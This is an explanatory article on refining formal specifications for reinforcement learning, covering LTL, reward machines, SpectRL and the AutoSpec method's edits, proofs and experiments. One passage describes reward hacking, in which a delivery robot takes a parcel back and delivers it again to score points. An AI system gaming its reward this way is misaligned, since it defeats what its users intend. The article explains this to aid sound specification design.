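# Refining reinforcement learning specifications with human guidance

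## What is a formal specification of a reinforcement learning task, and how can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. A formal specification of its task defines success in a form that a computer can check, such as a logical formula, a small automaton or a function that awards points. People usually write the specification before they have watched the agent do anything, and the first draft often fails to match what they had in mind. Refinement means changing the draft so that it fits the behaviour the person would accept, or so that an agent can learn from it. A change that serves one of these aims can damage the other.

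### States, actions, policies and rewards

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. For a delivery robot, a state could be its location and what it is carrying. The agent is not given these probabilities and has to learn about them by acting. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Because the surroundings are partly random, the same policy can produce a different trajectory each time.

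Most reinforcement learning specifies the task with a reward function, which returns a number for each state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This sum is usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards count more.

Reward values are hard to choose. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that reward design mixes two problems: stating what the agent should accomplish, and guiding it there. The designer of a warehouse robot has to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for delivering a box, and whether to reward progress along the way. Some tasks also can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their example is a trip from one place to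 another and back. Midway, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already reached the far end, and such a reward can't take that into account.

### Facts, traces and temporal logic

A logical specification accepts or rejects a run, whereas a reward function gives it a score. A person writes the specification in a vocabulary of named facts, which the labelling function provides by mapping each raw state to the facts that hold there. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a robot in a building with facts such as kitchen, lab, charger and wifi (within range of the router). The robot's continuous path then becomes a trace, a sequence of sets of facts: {lab, charger, wifi}; {lab, wifi}; {kitchen, wifi}; and so on. The trace omits everything outside the vocabulary, so if no fact records a spilt drink, no formula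 over these facts can forbid spilling.

Linear temporal logic, LTL for short, takes the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, implies) and adds operators for time:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.

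Nesting these operators gives useful patterns. G F kitchen means the robot keeps coming back to the kitchen, and G(a → F b) means a response b follows every request a. Classical LTL is defined over infinite runs. A robot's run ends, so the examples below use the finite-trace version, LTLf, in which X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step.

Signal temporal logic replaces named facts with inequalities on measured quantities, and its operators can carry time limits, such as "eventually, within 60 seconds". It also gives each run a robustness, a number that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. For "always", the robustness is the margin at the worst moment, and for "eventually" it is the margin at the best moment. Suppose a robot must always stay within 10 metres of a router, and its distances at three moments are 4, 7 and 12 metres. The margins are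 6, 3 and −2, so the robustness is −2 and the run violates the formula. A run that strayed as far as 30 metres would have a robustness of −20. Distinguishing near misses from gross failures helps in training, because an agent told only that its run was rejected has no signal to improve on.

### Reward machines and SpectRL

Two other languages come from reinforcement learning itself. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, the reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that reads the current facts at each step and outputs rewards. In the paper's office example, the agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to another when the labelling function indicates coffee. From there, reaching the office ends the run with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration at any point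 ends it with no reward. The machine's state records how far the task has progressed, which a plain reward function cannot do. The reward can therefore depend on both the agent's location and its progress, and ordinary learning algorithms can use the two together. Because this memory is finite, a reward machine cannot specify a task that depends on an unlimited count of visits.

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani designed the language SpectRL, which they set out in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020). It has four constructs. "Achieve b" requires the agent to reach a state where b holds. "φ ensuring b" requires it to satisfy φ with b holding in every state on the way. "φ1; φ2" requires φ1 first and then φ2, and "φ1 or φ2" leaves the choice open. One of their examples is

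achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0),

which sends a robot to q and then to p, clear of the obstacles O and with fuel left throughout. A compiler turns such a formula into rewards, including the intermediate ones that people otherwise tune by hand. The language has no construct for repetition. One delivery round is "achieve pickup; achieve deliver", and three rounds take six such clauses.

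### Satisfaction probability

A formula applies to a single run, but a policy can produce many different runs. A policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that a run it produces meets the specification. Learning from a logical specification means searching for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability.

Maximising the probability of satisfying a specification can lead to a different choice from maximising discounted reward, as an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues shows. An agent must eventually reach a goal and has two actions. The first takes it to the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. The second takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step. The first action satisfies the specification with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, because the agent eventually moves from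 the waiting state to the goal. But if the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the paper's formulas give an expected discounted sum of 4.5 for the first action and about 0.74 for the second. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the first action.

If the task has a fixed number of steps, the mismatch goes away, because a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise, has the same best policy as the formula itself. But this reward is sparse, so an agent receives no signal until it first completes the task.

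### A delivery robot and its draft

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Its user remarks that an object should be delivered after a pickup. The natural translation is

G(pickup → F deliver),

which will serve as the draft. What the user means is stricter: each pickup is followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. In LTLf that is

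G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

The user's remark was true. It just left part of the requirement out, and short traces show which part.

| Trace | Draft | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| {pickup}; {deliver} | accepts | accepts |
| {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} | accepts | rejects |
| {pickup, deliver} | accepts | rejects |
| { }; { } | accepts | accepts |

In the trace with two pickups, a single delivery at the end satisfies the draft for both, because "eventually" places no limit on what happens in between. The intended formula fails at the first step because it forbids another pickup from the next step until a delivery occurs, and the second pickup comes in that next step. In the trace {pickup, deliver}, both events occur in the same step. The draft accepts this because F includes the present step, while the X in the intended formula rules it out by requiring a delivery in a later step.

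The last row shows that the intended formula may also be incomplete. A robot that never touches anything satisfies both formulas, since each constrains only what happens after a pickup. If the user also wants something carried, the specification needs a further clause such as F pickup. Intended behaviour is the set of runs the user would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down, and a formula that looks faithful to it can still miss something.

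### Four faults

Trained people, as well as beginners, make mistakes when they draft specifications. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. The students got 47% of answers wrong in each of two rounds, and researchers with prior exposure to the logic got 28% wrong. Both figures probably overstate the error rate on everyday formulas, because the team had picked questions that provoked misconceptions in an earlier round. The researchers' figure also rests on only 58 answers. Still, the study began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed. The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues contains what looks like a similar slip. It translates "avoid the epoxy floor" as ¬G epoxy, which, by the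 tutorial's own definitions, a robot satisfies if it is off the epoxy for even one moment. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy.

Tightening or loosening a draft specification can repair it. A tightened specification accepts only behaviour that the draft accepted, while a loosened one accepts some behaviour that the draft rejected.

The epoxy formula and the delivery draft both accept unwanted behaviour, so they need to be tightened. Every trace that satisfies the intended delivery formula also satisfies the draft (a later section explains how to prove this), so the repair only has to exclude traces. The most common error in the study by Greenman and colleagues, a missing "always", often makes a formula too permissive in the same way. Without its G ("always"), the delivery draft would constrain only the first step, and a robot that waited one step, picked up a parcel and kept it would satisfy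 the formula.

A draft can also reject wanted behaviour. Suppose the user had written G(pickup → X deliver), which requires delivery at the very next step. It rejects {pickup}; { }; {deliver}, a good run for a robot that has to cross a corridor before delivering. Only loosening the draft can fix this, since tightening by definition never readmits a rejected run. A more extreme example comes from the study's answers about a panel of lights, where one answer was G(Red) U (not Red) instead of the expected Red U (not Red). If the red light is on at the start, G(Red) requires it to stay on forever, so it can never go off as the formula also requires. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but under the definition of "until" given above, it accepts runs in which the light is off at the first step and rejects all others.

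A draft can have both faults at once. F(pickup ∧ X deliver) accepts {pickup}; {deliver}; {pickup}, in which the last parcel is never delivered, and rejects the slow but good run through the corridor. Repairing it means both excluding some traces it accepts and admitting some it rejects.

Sometimes the labelling function is wrong even though the formula is right. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coffee sensor that is correct 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. Coffee is available in 2 of the grid's 108 cells. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the cells, the sensor fires 198 times at coffee and 106 times elsewhere, so coffee is present in only about 65% of the 304 cases where it fires. That percentage would be higher for a robot that heads straight for the coffee machine,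 since it spends more of its time where the coffee is. A robot that trusts the sensor will sometimes set off for the office without coffee, and a method that learns reward machines from such traces can learn the wrong machine.

When the labels are wrong, the person has to correct them rather than rewrite the formula, or the method has to account for uncertainty about them, as Parac and colleagues' method does by using probabilities of facts. Correcting a label changes which trajectories the specification accepts, and whether it accepts more or fewer depends on where the fact appears in the formula. If "deliver" wrongly covers the corridor outside the office, restricting it to the office tightens the delivery draft, because fewer runs count as deliveries. Narrowing a "pickup" label that wrongly covers every shelf the robot brushes against loosens the draft, because fewer moments create an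 obligation. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the harder case where the learner knows neither the reward machine nor the labelling function.

The remaining fault is that a draft can be correct but too coarse for an agent to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a nine-room building in which the agent must reach a middle region and then a goal. The middle region includes a trap that the agent cannot leave. The draft states the task correctly, because a run that ends in the trap never reaches the goal and is rejected. But an algorithm that trains the two legs separately counts any entry into the middle region as success on the first leg, so it may teach the agent to walk into the trap. The paper's method, AutoSpec, removes the trap from the region.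 This tightens the specification, but removing the trap by itself rules out no successful runs, since no run through the trap could have reached the goal.

Ambadkar and colleagues reserve the word "refinement" for changes of this kind, as formal methods papers generally do. They guarantee soundness, which means that any trajectory satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original draft. Soundness does not guarantee that the refined specification captures what the user wants. For example, G ¬pickup ("never pick anything up") is a sound tightening of the delivery draft, because every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the draft. It is also about as easy to learn as possible, since an idle robot satisfies it with probability 1, but it is useless to someone who wants parcels delivered. Loosening a specification can also make the task easier by requiring less of the agent, but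 then a trajectory that satisfies the new specification may not satisfy the draft.

Reward functions can have similar faults, but "tightening" and "loosening" do not apply to them exactly, because a reward function ranks runs instead of accepting a fixed set of them. The function a person writes is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the unobserved reward function that would express what they want. If the delivery robot gets one point per delivery, it can take a parcel back off the desk and deliver it again for another point. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour the person does not want. The counterpart of tightening would be to rank such runs lower.

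### What a person can contribute

The agent's failures can show that a draft specification is hard to learn from. To detect that the draft specifies something other than what the person intended, a method needs information from that person, which can take several forms.

| Guidance | Example for the delivery robot | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "No" to {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} | Whether one behaviour is acceptable, without the reason |
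| Demonstration | The person steers the robot through a delivery | One behaviour the person considers good; nothing direct about what is forbidden |
| Comparison | "The run with one parcel at a time is better" | Which of two runs ranks higher, though both may be unacceptable |
| Comment | "It should deliver after a pickup" | Part of the reason, in words that still need translating |
| Approval of an edit | "Yes" to replacing the draft with the longer formula | Whether the person agrees to the change, provided they can read it |

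Labels and comments complement each other, and Roy and Huang combine them. Their learner collects yes-or-no labels on traces and can also query the user, for example about whether something required is missing. They deliberately do not ask users to approve a finished formula, because they do not expect non-experts to be able to judge whether a formula precisely captures their intention.

Comparisons need a model before a computer can use them, since people are inconsistent and a single answer proves little. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It supposes that each run has a hidden score R, and that the person prefers run A to run B with probability

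P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If the run with one parcel at a time has a score of 2 and the run with two pickups has a score of 1, the person picks the one-parcel run with probability 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the person's recorded answers most probable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and no score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The model also gives 0.5 both when a person finds two runs equally good and when they cannot tell them apart and guess.

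## How can a specification be tightened using the agent's own failures?

When a draft specification is correct but too coarse to learn from, a program can sometimes repair it without asking anyone, because the agent's failed runs show which part of the task causes trouble. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar and colleagues illustrated with the nine-room trap, does this for specifications written in SpectRL. It runs on top of an existing learning algorithm, finds the part of the task where the trained agent fails, and tightens the specification there.

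The idea comes from formal verification. *AutoSpec* (Ambadkar, 2024), a conference poster, calls its approach "CEGAR-inspired". CEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a verifier checks a simplified model of a system and adds detail to the model whenever the check raises a false alarm. CEGAR leaves the property being checked unchanged, but AutoSpec edits the specification itself, so it matters a good deal what each edit preserves. An earlier reinforcement learning paper, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), split a task such as "reach the exit with probability at least 0.95" into subtasks and updated the subtask specifications when the learned policies fell short. The claim of Ambadkar and colleagues to have the first systematic approach therefore needs some qualification. They add a set of geometric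 edits to the regions and routes in a logical specification.

### The graph behind the formula

AutoSpec edits a graph instead of the text of the formula. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* how to turn any SpectRL formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of the state space, each edge is the task of getting from one region to another, and the graph has no directed cycles. In one of their examples, a robot starts in the bottom-left of nine rooms and must visit the top-left or bottom-right room, then the top-right, without touching an obstacle. The graph has a vertex for each corner room and four edges, two from the start to the alternatives and two from these to the top-right room.

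AutoSpec's version of the graph gives each edge e a set of safe states, β(e). The region of a vertex u is denoted β(u). An edge e from u to u′ is a reach-avoid task in which the agent starts in β(u) and must reach β(u′) without leaving β(e). A run satisfies the specification if it completes, in order, the task of every edge on some path from the first vertex to a final one.

DiRL, the learning algorithm that Jothimurugan and colleagues built on this graph, trains a separate policy for each edge it needs and estimates by sampling how often the policy succeeds. It then finds the path whose success rates have the highest product by running Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with each edge's length set to −log P, where P is the edge's success rate. A path with rates 0.9 and 0.8 has a product of 0.72 and beats one with rates 0.95 and 0.5, whose product is 0.475. An agent that follows the chosen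 policies in turn satisfies the specification with a probability at least as high as the product. This bound holds only if each rate is measured from the states where the earlier policies actually arrive, so DiRL trains and tests every edge from those states.

In *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) object that DiRL spends a fixed number of steps on every edge it tries, including hopeless ones. In their algorithm, LSTS, a "teacher" program picks an edge and a "student" agent practises it for a short burst. The teacher first samples the available edges evenly, then favours those where the student is improving. In one test, the agent can open a door with either of two keys, one much further from the door. LSTS learns the route through the nearer key and stops practising the other. The team reports that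 this takes orders of magnitude fewer steps than DiRL.

### Finding and editing a failing edge

The user of AutoSpec sets a threshold p, the minimum acceptable success probability. AutoSpec builds the abstract graph and calls the base algorithm, which may be DiRL or LSTS, to train policies for its edges. When an edge's policy succeeds with probability below p, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries four kinds of edit in order, from small changes to regions to changes in the shape of the graph. It trains a new policy for each edited edge and keeps the first edit that raises the success probability above p. The base algorithm then relearns policies for the updated graph, and AutoSpec moves on to the next edge.

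To see what the edits do, suppose a delivery robot works in a hall 10 metres long and 8 metres wide. One edge takes it from a shelf area (x from 0 to 2, y from 0 to 4) to an office area (x from 8 to 10, y from 0 to 4). The safe set is the whole hall except a stairwell (x from 4 to 6, y from 0 to 2). AutoSpec samples five runs.

| Run | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (5, 4) | (8, 2), in the office |
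| B | (2, 3) | (5, 6) | (8, 4), in the office |
| C | (1, 4) | (4, 5) | (9, 3), in the office |
| D | (1, 1) | not used | (3, 1), then (4, 1), in the stairwell |
| E | (2, 1) | not used | (3, 2), then (4, 2), in the stairwell |

SeqRefine comes first and changes both the target region and the safe set. Its ReachRefine step takes the states in the target region that the sampled runs reached and finds their convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them. The part of the old target inside the hull becomes the new target. In this example, the new target is the triangle with corners (8, 2), (8, 4) and (9, 3), which covers 1 of the office area's 8 square metres. The AvoidRefine step finds the convex hull of the last k states of every run that ended outside the safe set, and removes it from the safe set. With k = 2, it removes the square metre just in front of the stairwell, where x runs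 from 3 to 4 and y from 1 to 2.

For any fixed policy, tightening the specification in either way lowers the chance of completing the edge or leaves it the same, so it cannot raise the best satisfaction probability that a policy could achieve. Tightening can still improve training. With a penalty one metre before the stairs, the robot may learn to turn away in time, and a smaller target may give it a more precise goal.

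If SeqRefine fails, AddRefine splits the journey in two. It takes the midpoints of the successful runs and makes a waypoint from the part of their hull that lies in the safe set. In the example, the waypoint is the triangle with corners (5, 4), (5, 6) and (4, 5), beyond the stairwell. The robot then learns two short tasks, because the old edge is replaced by one from the shelf to the waypoint and another from the waypoint to the office. Both new edges keep the old edge's safe set.

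PastRefine deals with bad starting points. Runs A, B and C began at y = 3 or above and succeeded, while D and E began at y = 1 and failed. PastRefine finds a line that separates the two groups, such as y = 2 (or a hyperplane, when the state has more than two coordinates). It then creates a new vertex for the part of the shelf area above the line, gives it the same incoming edges as the shelf, and makes the failing edge start there. The same step can exclude the trap in the nine-room building. ReachRefine would not exclude it when refining the edge into the middle region, because a run that enters the trap has already reached that region and counts towards the hull.

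The paper's pseudocode for PastRefine leaves the new region ambiguous. It selects the states in a set S on the successful side of the line, but S denotes the sampled starting points in one place and the whole state space in another. If S means the sampled points, the new region is almost impossible to hit again in a continuous space. If S means all states, the new "shelf" includes everything in the hall above y = 2, and the robot could skip the actual shelf. The sensible reading is that the new region is the part of the old shelf area on the successful side, which is also what the soundness proof requires.

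OrRefine, the last resort, looks for a detour through regions already in the graph. Suppose the graph also has a vertex for a lab, with its own edge to the office. OrRefine adds an edge from the shelf to the lab and gives it the safe set of the failing edge. It also narrows the safe set of the existing edge from the lab to the office, keeping only states that were safe for both that edge and the failing edge. If the agent can't reach the lab either, OrRefine can try the regions that lead to the lab.

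### Why each edit is sound

Checking each edit against the preceding graph is enough to show that the final specification is sound, because a chain of sound edits connects that specification to the draft.

For SeqRefine, the new target lies inside the old target and the new safe set inside the old safe set, so a run that completes the edited edge also completes the old one. The target may be the starting region of later edges, but a run that leaves from the smaller region also leaves from the larger. For AddRefine, a run that completes both new edges starts at the shelf, ends in the office and stays in β(e) throughout, so it satisfies the old edge even though it also visits the waypoint. For PastRefine, a run that passes through part of the shelf area also passes through the shelf area, and the other conditions are unchanged.

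OrRefine's detour allows only behaviour that the draft specification already accepted. A run that takes the detour starts at the shelf, in β(u), and stays in β(e) as far as the lab. Because OrRefine narrowed the second leg, the run also stays in β(e) from the lab to the office, where it ends in β(u′). The old direct edge required nothing more, so the edit only marks out a route by which the agent can learn this behaviour. The narrowing also rejects runs through the lab that relied on states outside β(e). The paper argues for OrRefine on the grounds that the detour uses only existing vertices and respects the original safety constraints, but those two conditions are not enough by themselves. In a graph that leads from a start through A and then B to a goal, a new edge from the start straight to B could meet both conditions and still let the robot skip A.

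The arguments for AddRefine and OrRefine both join two stretches of a run, which works when each edge has a single set of safe states. In the original graphs of Jothimurugan and colleagues, an edge can instead have an ordered condition, such as "stay in the yard, then keep to the path", when a formula puts two subtasks with different "ensuring" clauses one after the other. If AddRefine copied this condition onto both halves of an edge, with a waypoint where yard and path overlap, the robot could go from yard to path, back to the yard and onto the path again, which the original edge forbids. Giving the second half the condition "keep to the path" would restore soundness but would reject some good runs. Ambadkar and colleagues define each edge with a single set of safe states, so their theorem does not cover edges with ordered conditions.

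### Why AutoSpec can miss a repair

AutoSpec is not complete, meaning that it may find no useful tightening even when one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no refinement method can be both sound and complete. Their reason is that in environments that can simulate any computer program, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given policy meets even the simplest kind of specification, "reach region G with probability at least p".

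*On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015), cited for the undecidability result, studies programs that make random choices as they run. No algorithm can decide whether such a program halts with probability 1, and the problem is harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs. Reaching region G corresponds to halting.

In the same work, Kaminski and Katoen proved that an algorithm can approximate the expected outcome of such a program from below, as closely as anyone likes. To approximate the probability of halting, the algorithm simulates every sequence of coin tosses up to some length, adds up the probabilities of those on which the program halts, and then increases the length. If a policy reaches G with probability strictly above p, this search eventually confirms it; otherwise, the search may never end. So a method that had a program describing its environment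 could in principle try candidate tightenings until it confirmed a good one, but it could not always determine that no good one exists.

The obstacle disappears in a finite environment with known probabilities, because one can calculate a policy's success probability exactly. AutoSpec would still be incomplete there because it tries only four kinds of edit and builds most of them from successful runs, which it may not have.

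### What the experiments found

Ambadkar and colleagues set p to 0.99, which coarse drafts rarely reach, to observe the effects of successive edits. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and ran each trained edge policy 1,000 times to estimate its success rate. They then estimated the success rate for a whole task by multiplying the rates along the best path. The first tests used DiRL as the base algorithm in nine-room environments, each built around one kind of fault.

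| Edit | Fault in the environment | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachRefine | Part of the goal region is blocked off | 15% | 85% |
| AvoidRefine | The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | The route crosses several rooms | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Some starting points cannot reach the goal | 40% | 80% |

In the test of OrRefine, the task offered two middle regions, and the edge from one of them to the goal was blocked. SeqRefine and PastRefine couldn't help because no run on that edge succeeded. OrRefine added an edge between the two middle regions, which let the robot reach the goal through the other one. Each environment contains the fault that its edit can remove, so these tests show that the edits work when the diagnosis is right, but not how often real drafts have such faults.

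A larger test used 100 rooms and a task in which the agent had to visit m1 or m2, then m3, then m4 or m5, then the goal. With DiRL as the base algorithm, the success rate rose from near 0 to about 60%. AutoSpec trimmed the target at m1, restricted the starting region at m3, and found routes through m2 where direct paths failed.

With LSTS on the same task, AutoSpec made no improvement. The edges to m4, m5 and the goal had a success rate of 0%, so there were no successful runs from which to compute a hull or a separating line, and AutoSpec reported that it could not refine them. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to LSTS spreading its practice over many edges without exploring any of them deeply. Practicing in short bursts saves LSTS many steps, but it left AutoSpec without the data it needed. AutoSpec therefore has the least data on the edges that most need repair, those that fail every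 time.

The team also generated five random 100-room environments, one per seed. The start and goal were in opposite corners, the other regions were placed at random, and each pair of neighbouring rooms had a door with probability 0.5. DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. AutoSpec succeeded about 60% of the time according to the main text, but about 50% according to the appendix. The results for single edges also differ. The main text reports that refinement raised success on critical edges from below 20% to above 90%, while the appendix describes a bottleneck in four of the five environments where success rose from 10–15% to only 50–70%. Random door placement can also make the goal unreachable, and even one such environment among the five would limit any method's average to 80%.

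AutoSpec's published procedure keeps an edit only if it raises the edge's success rate above p. With p = 0.99, it would have discarded the bottleneck edit that reached 70%, so the experiments apparently kept edits that helped without reaching the threshold. That rule is reasonable, but it isn't in the paper, and anyone who implements the paper as written can expect AutoSpec to reject most of its repairs.

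The last test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a red region and then a green one, with an invisible wall in the way. ReachRefine cut off the part of the red region behind the wall, and PastRefine kept only the positions in the red region from which the arm could get to the green one. Both edits gave better results than DiRL alone. The paper presents this as a high-dimensional test, although the state consists only of the gripper's three-dimensional position and the goal's position.

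AutoSpec needs modestly more computation than DiRL. In the random 100-room environments, DiRL took about 240 seconds to train and evaluate eight edges on a laptop processor, and AutoSpec took 390 seconds on average because it trained four to seven more edges. DiRL did not get the extra 150 seconds in the comparison. Its success rate had stopped improving, so more time would probably not have raised it to AutoSpec's, but a run with equal time would have shown whether it did.

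### Sound edits that do harm

A specification that no run can satisfy counts as a sound tightening of any draft, because no run can satisfy it and violate the draft. AutoSpec can produce one when none of the sampled runs reached the target region. ReachRefine then takes the hull of an empty set, so the new target is empty. The theorem does not rule this out, so learnability has to be tested separately. AutoSpec does this by training a policy on the edited edge, and it detects the problem when the policy never succeeds.

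AvoidRefine can create an impossible edge even with plenty of data. Suppose a wall runs along x = 5, and the only way through is a door between y = 3 and y = 5. Two runs miss the door and hit the wall on either side of it. One run ends with the states (4, 2) and (5, 2), and the other with (4, 6) and (5, 6). The hull of these four points is the rectangle from x = 4 to 5 and y = 2 to 6, which contains the whole door, although nothing went wrong there. Once AvoidRefine removes the rectangle from the safe set, the robot has no permitted way through the wall.

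In the nine-room test, AvoidRefine also closed the narrow door below the goal, but a wider door remained open. Retraining would reveal the difference between the two cases. But the pseudocode tests AvoidRefine and ReachRefine together, so a bad hull around the crash sites can lead AutoSpec to reject a good change to the target as well. Drawing a separate hull around each cluster of crash sites would leave the door in this example open.

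PastRefine can make one edge look better by making the edge before it worse. Suppose the robot reaches the shelf area 90% of the time and is equally likely to arrive in the upper or the lower half. From the upper half it reaches the office 80% of the time, and from the lower half it never does. The second edge then succeeds 40% of the time, and the whole task 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time. PastRefine keeps only the upper half, which raises the second edge's success rate from 40% to 80%, the same figures as in the nine-room test. But the old policy for the first edge now reaches its target only 45% of the time, so the whole task still succeeds 0.45 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. The whole task improves only if the robot learns to aim for the upper half. If it can reach the upper half as reliably as it used to reach the shelf area, the task's success rate doubles to 72%.

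AutoSpec retrains the graph after accepting an edit, which gives the robot a chance to learn this. But when deciding whether to accept the edit, it tests only the edge under repair. The published loop doesn't compare the whole task before and after the edit, or withdraw an edit that made an earlier edge too hard.

### The flowerbed and the absent user

Before training begins, a person writes the draft specification, defines the regions it refers to, and chooses the threshold and settings such as k and the number of sampled runs. AutoSpec then works "without user intervention", as Ambadkar and colleagues put it. In a summary of his doctoral thesis, Ambadkar (2026) writes that the refined specification "remains true to the user's original intent". The theorem proves the weaker claim that it remains true to the draft.

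Suppose a robot carries parcels across a garden from a gate at (0, 0) to a porch at (10, 0). The draft specification requires it to reach the porch and stay inside the garden. The user forgot to mention a flowerbed that lies across the direct route, where x is between 4 and 6 and y is between −1 and 1. If the robot learns to drive straight over the flowers, every run satisfies the draft, so no edge falls below the threshold and AutoSpec makes no repairs.

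Now suppose the edge does fail, because the robot often loses its way on the long crossing. AddRefine takes the midpoints of the successful runs, such as (5, 0.5), (5, −0.5) and (4.5, 0), and makes a waypoint from their hull. The hull lies entirely inside the flowerbed, so the refined specification requires the robot to cross the flowers on every delivery, which the draft only allowed. The edit is sound, and the robot may well learn the task faster. Other sound ways to tighten the specification would keep the robot off the flowers, but AutoSpec has no basis for preferring them because the robot's failures contain no information about flowers.

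Ambadkar and colleagues did not test human approval, so what follows is analysis. A person could approve each edit after it passes the training test and before AutoSpec updates the graph. The person would then see only edits that work. In the random 100-room environments, AutoSpec trained four to seven extra edges each time, so the person would have had at most about seven edits to review. In the garden, a map showing the proposed waypoint would probably be enough for the user to object. Her objection could then become a new safety constraint, "stay off the flowerbed", which AutoSpec could not have worked out from failed runs. A map is less helpful for a robot arm, where the hull is a solid shape in three or more dimensions, so the person would have to judge from sample runs instead.

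Approving edits would still not help if the robot drives over the flowers but always satisfies the draft specification, because AutoSpec then proposes no edit. To catch this, someone has to watch what the trained robot does even when it never fails.

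## What can be done when a specification asks for too much?

A tightened specification never accepts a run that the draft rejected, so tightening cannot fix a draft that no policy can meet or one that forbids something the person wants. If the best possible policy satisfies the draft 60% of the time, no policy can satisfy a tightened version more often than that. AutoSpec only tightens, so it can't help in either case. The remaining options are to loosen the specification, change what the robot can do, or discover that the draft was feasible after all.

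A draft that is too strict can still look feasible. If the office is two steps from the shelf, the robot cannot make any deliveries under the next-step rule G(pickup → X deliver), but it can satisfy the formula by never picking anything up. The conflict becomes apparent only when the user adds F pickup.

### Contradictory, impossible or not yet learned

Some formulas contradict themselves. For example, no run in any building satisfies F pickup ∧ G ¬pickup. A program can detect this from the formula alone by translating it into an automaton and checking whether the automaton accepts any trace.

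The formula F pickup ∧ G(pickup → X deliver) is consistent, since the trace {pickup}; {deliver} satisfies it. The task is impossible only where the shelf and the office are more than one step apart, and a program needs a model of the building to detect this. The program combines the model with the formula's automaton into a graph whose nodes pair a location with an automaton state, then searches for a path to an accepting state. If an exhaustive search finds none, the task is impossible in that model.

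Users can be surprised to find that a specification asks for too much. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) gives an example in which a robot must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in turn, then return to area 1 and stay there while avoiding area 2. This looks easy on the floor plan, but a fast robot can't follow its planned path exactly, so the planner adds a safety margin that enlarges the area to avoid and shrinks the areas to visit. The margin closes a gap that the user can see on the map, leaving no route from area 4 back to area 1 that avoids area 2.

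A reinforcement learning agent usually has no model of its environment to search. When it fails, the evidence is a success rate that has stopped rising, which looks the same whether the task is impossible, the training was too short or the reward was too sparse. A person who wrongly concludes that the task is impossible may give up a requirement that a better-trained agent would have met.

### Moving demands between subtasks

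Sometimes a program can respond to a shortfall without changing the task. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier work on splitting a task into subtasks. The overall task is to reach a goal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the user allows. The program gives each subtask a minimum success probability p and makes the sum of these values as small as possible while keeping some route to the goal that meets the overall requirement. Subtasks off that route need no training.

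Suppose the overall target is 0.90 and the route has two steps. The product of the two probabilities must be at least 0.90, and their sum is smallest when both equal √0.90, or about 0.949. Requiring 0.95 for each step is therefore enough, since 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Suppose the first step then reaches 0.92 in training and gets no further. The program adds the limit p₁ ≤ 0.92, solves the problem again and requires 0.90 / 0.92, or about 0.98, from the second step. The overall target stays at 0.90, so the user doesn't need to approve a change. If the first step had stalled below 0.90, this route could not have met the target even with a perfect second step.

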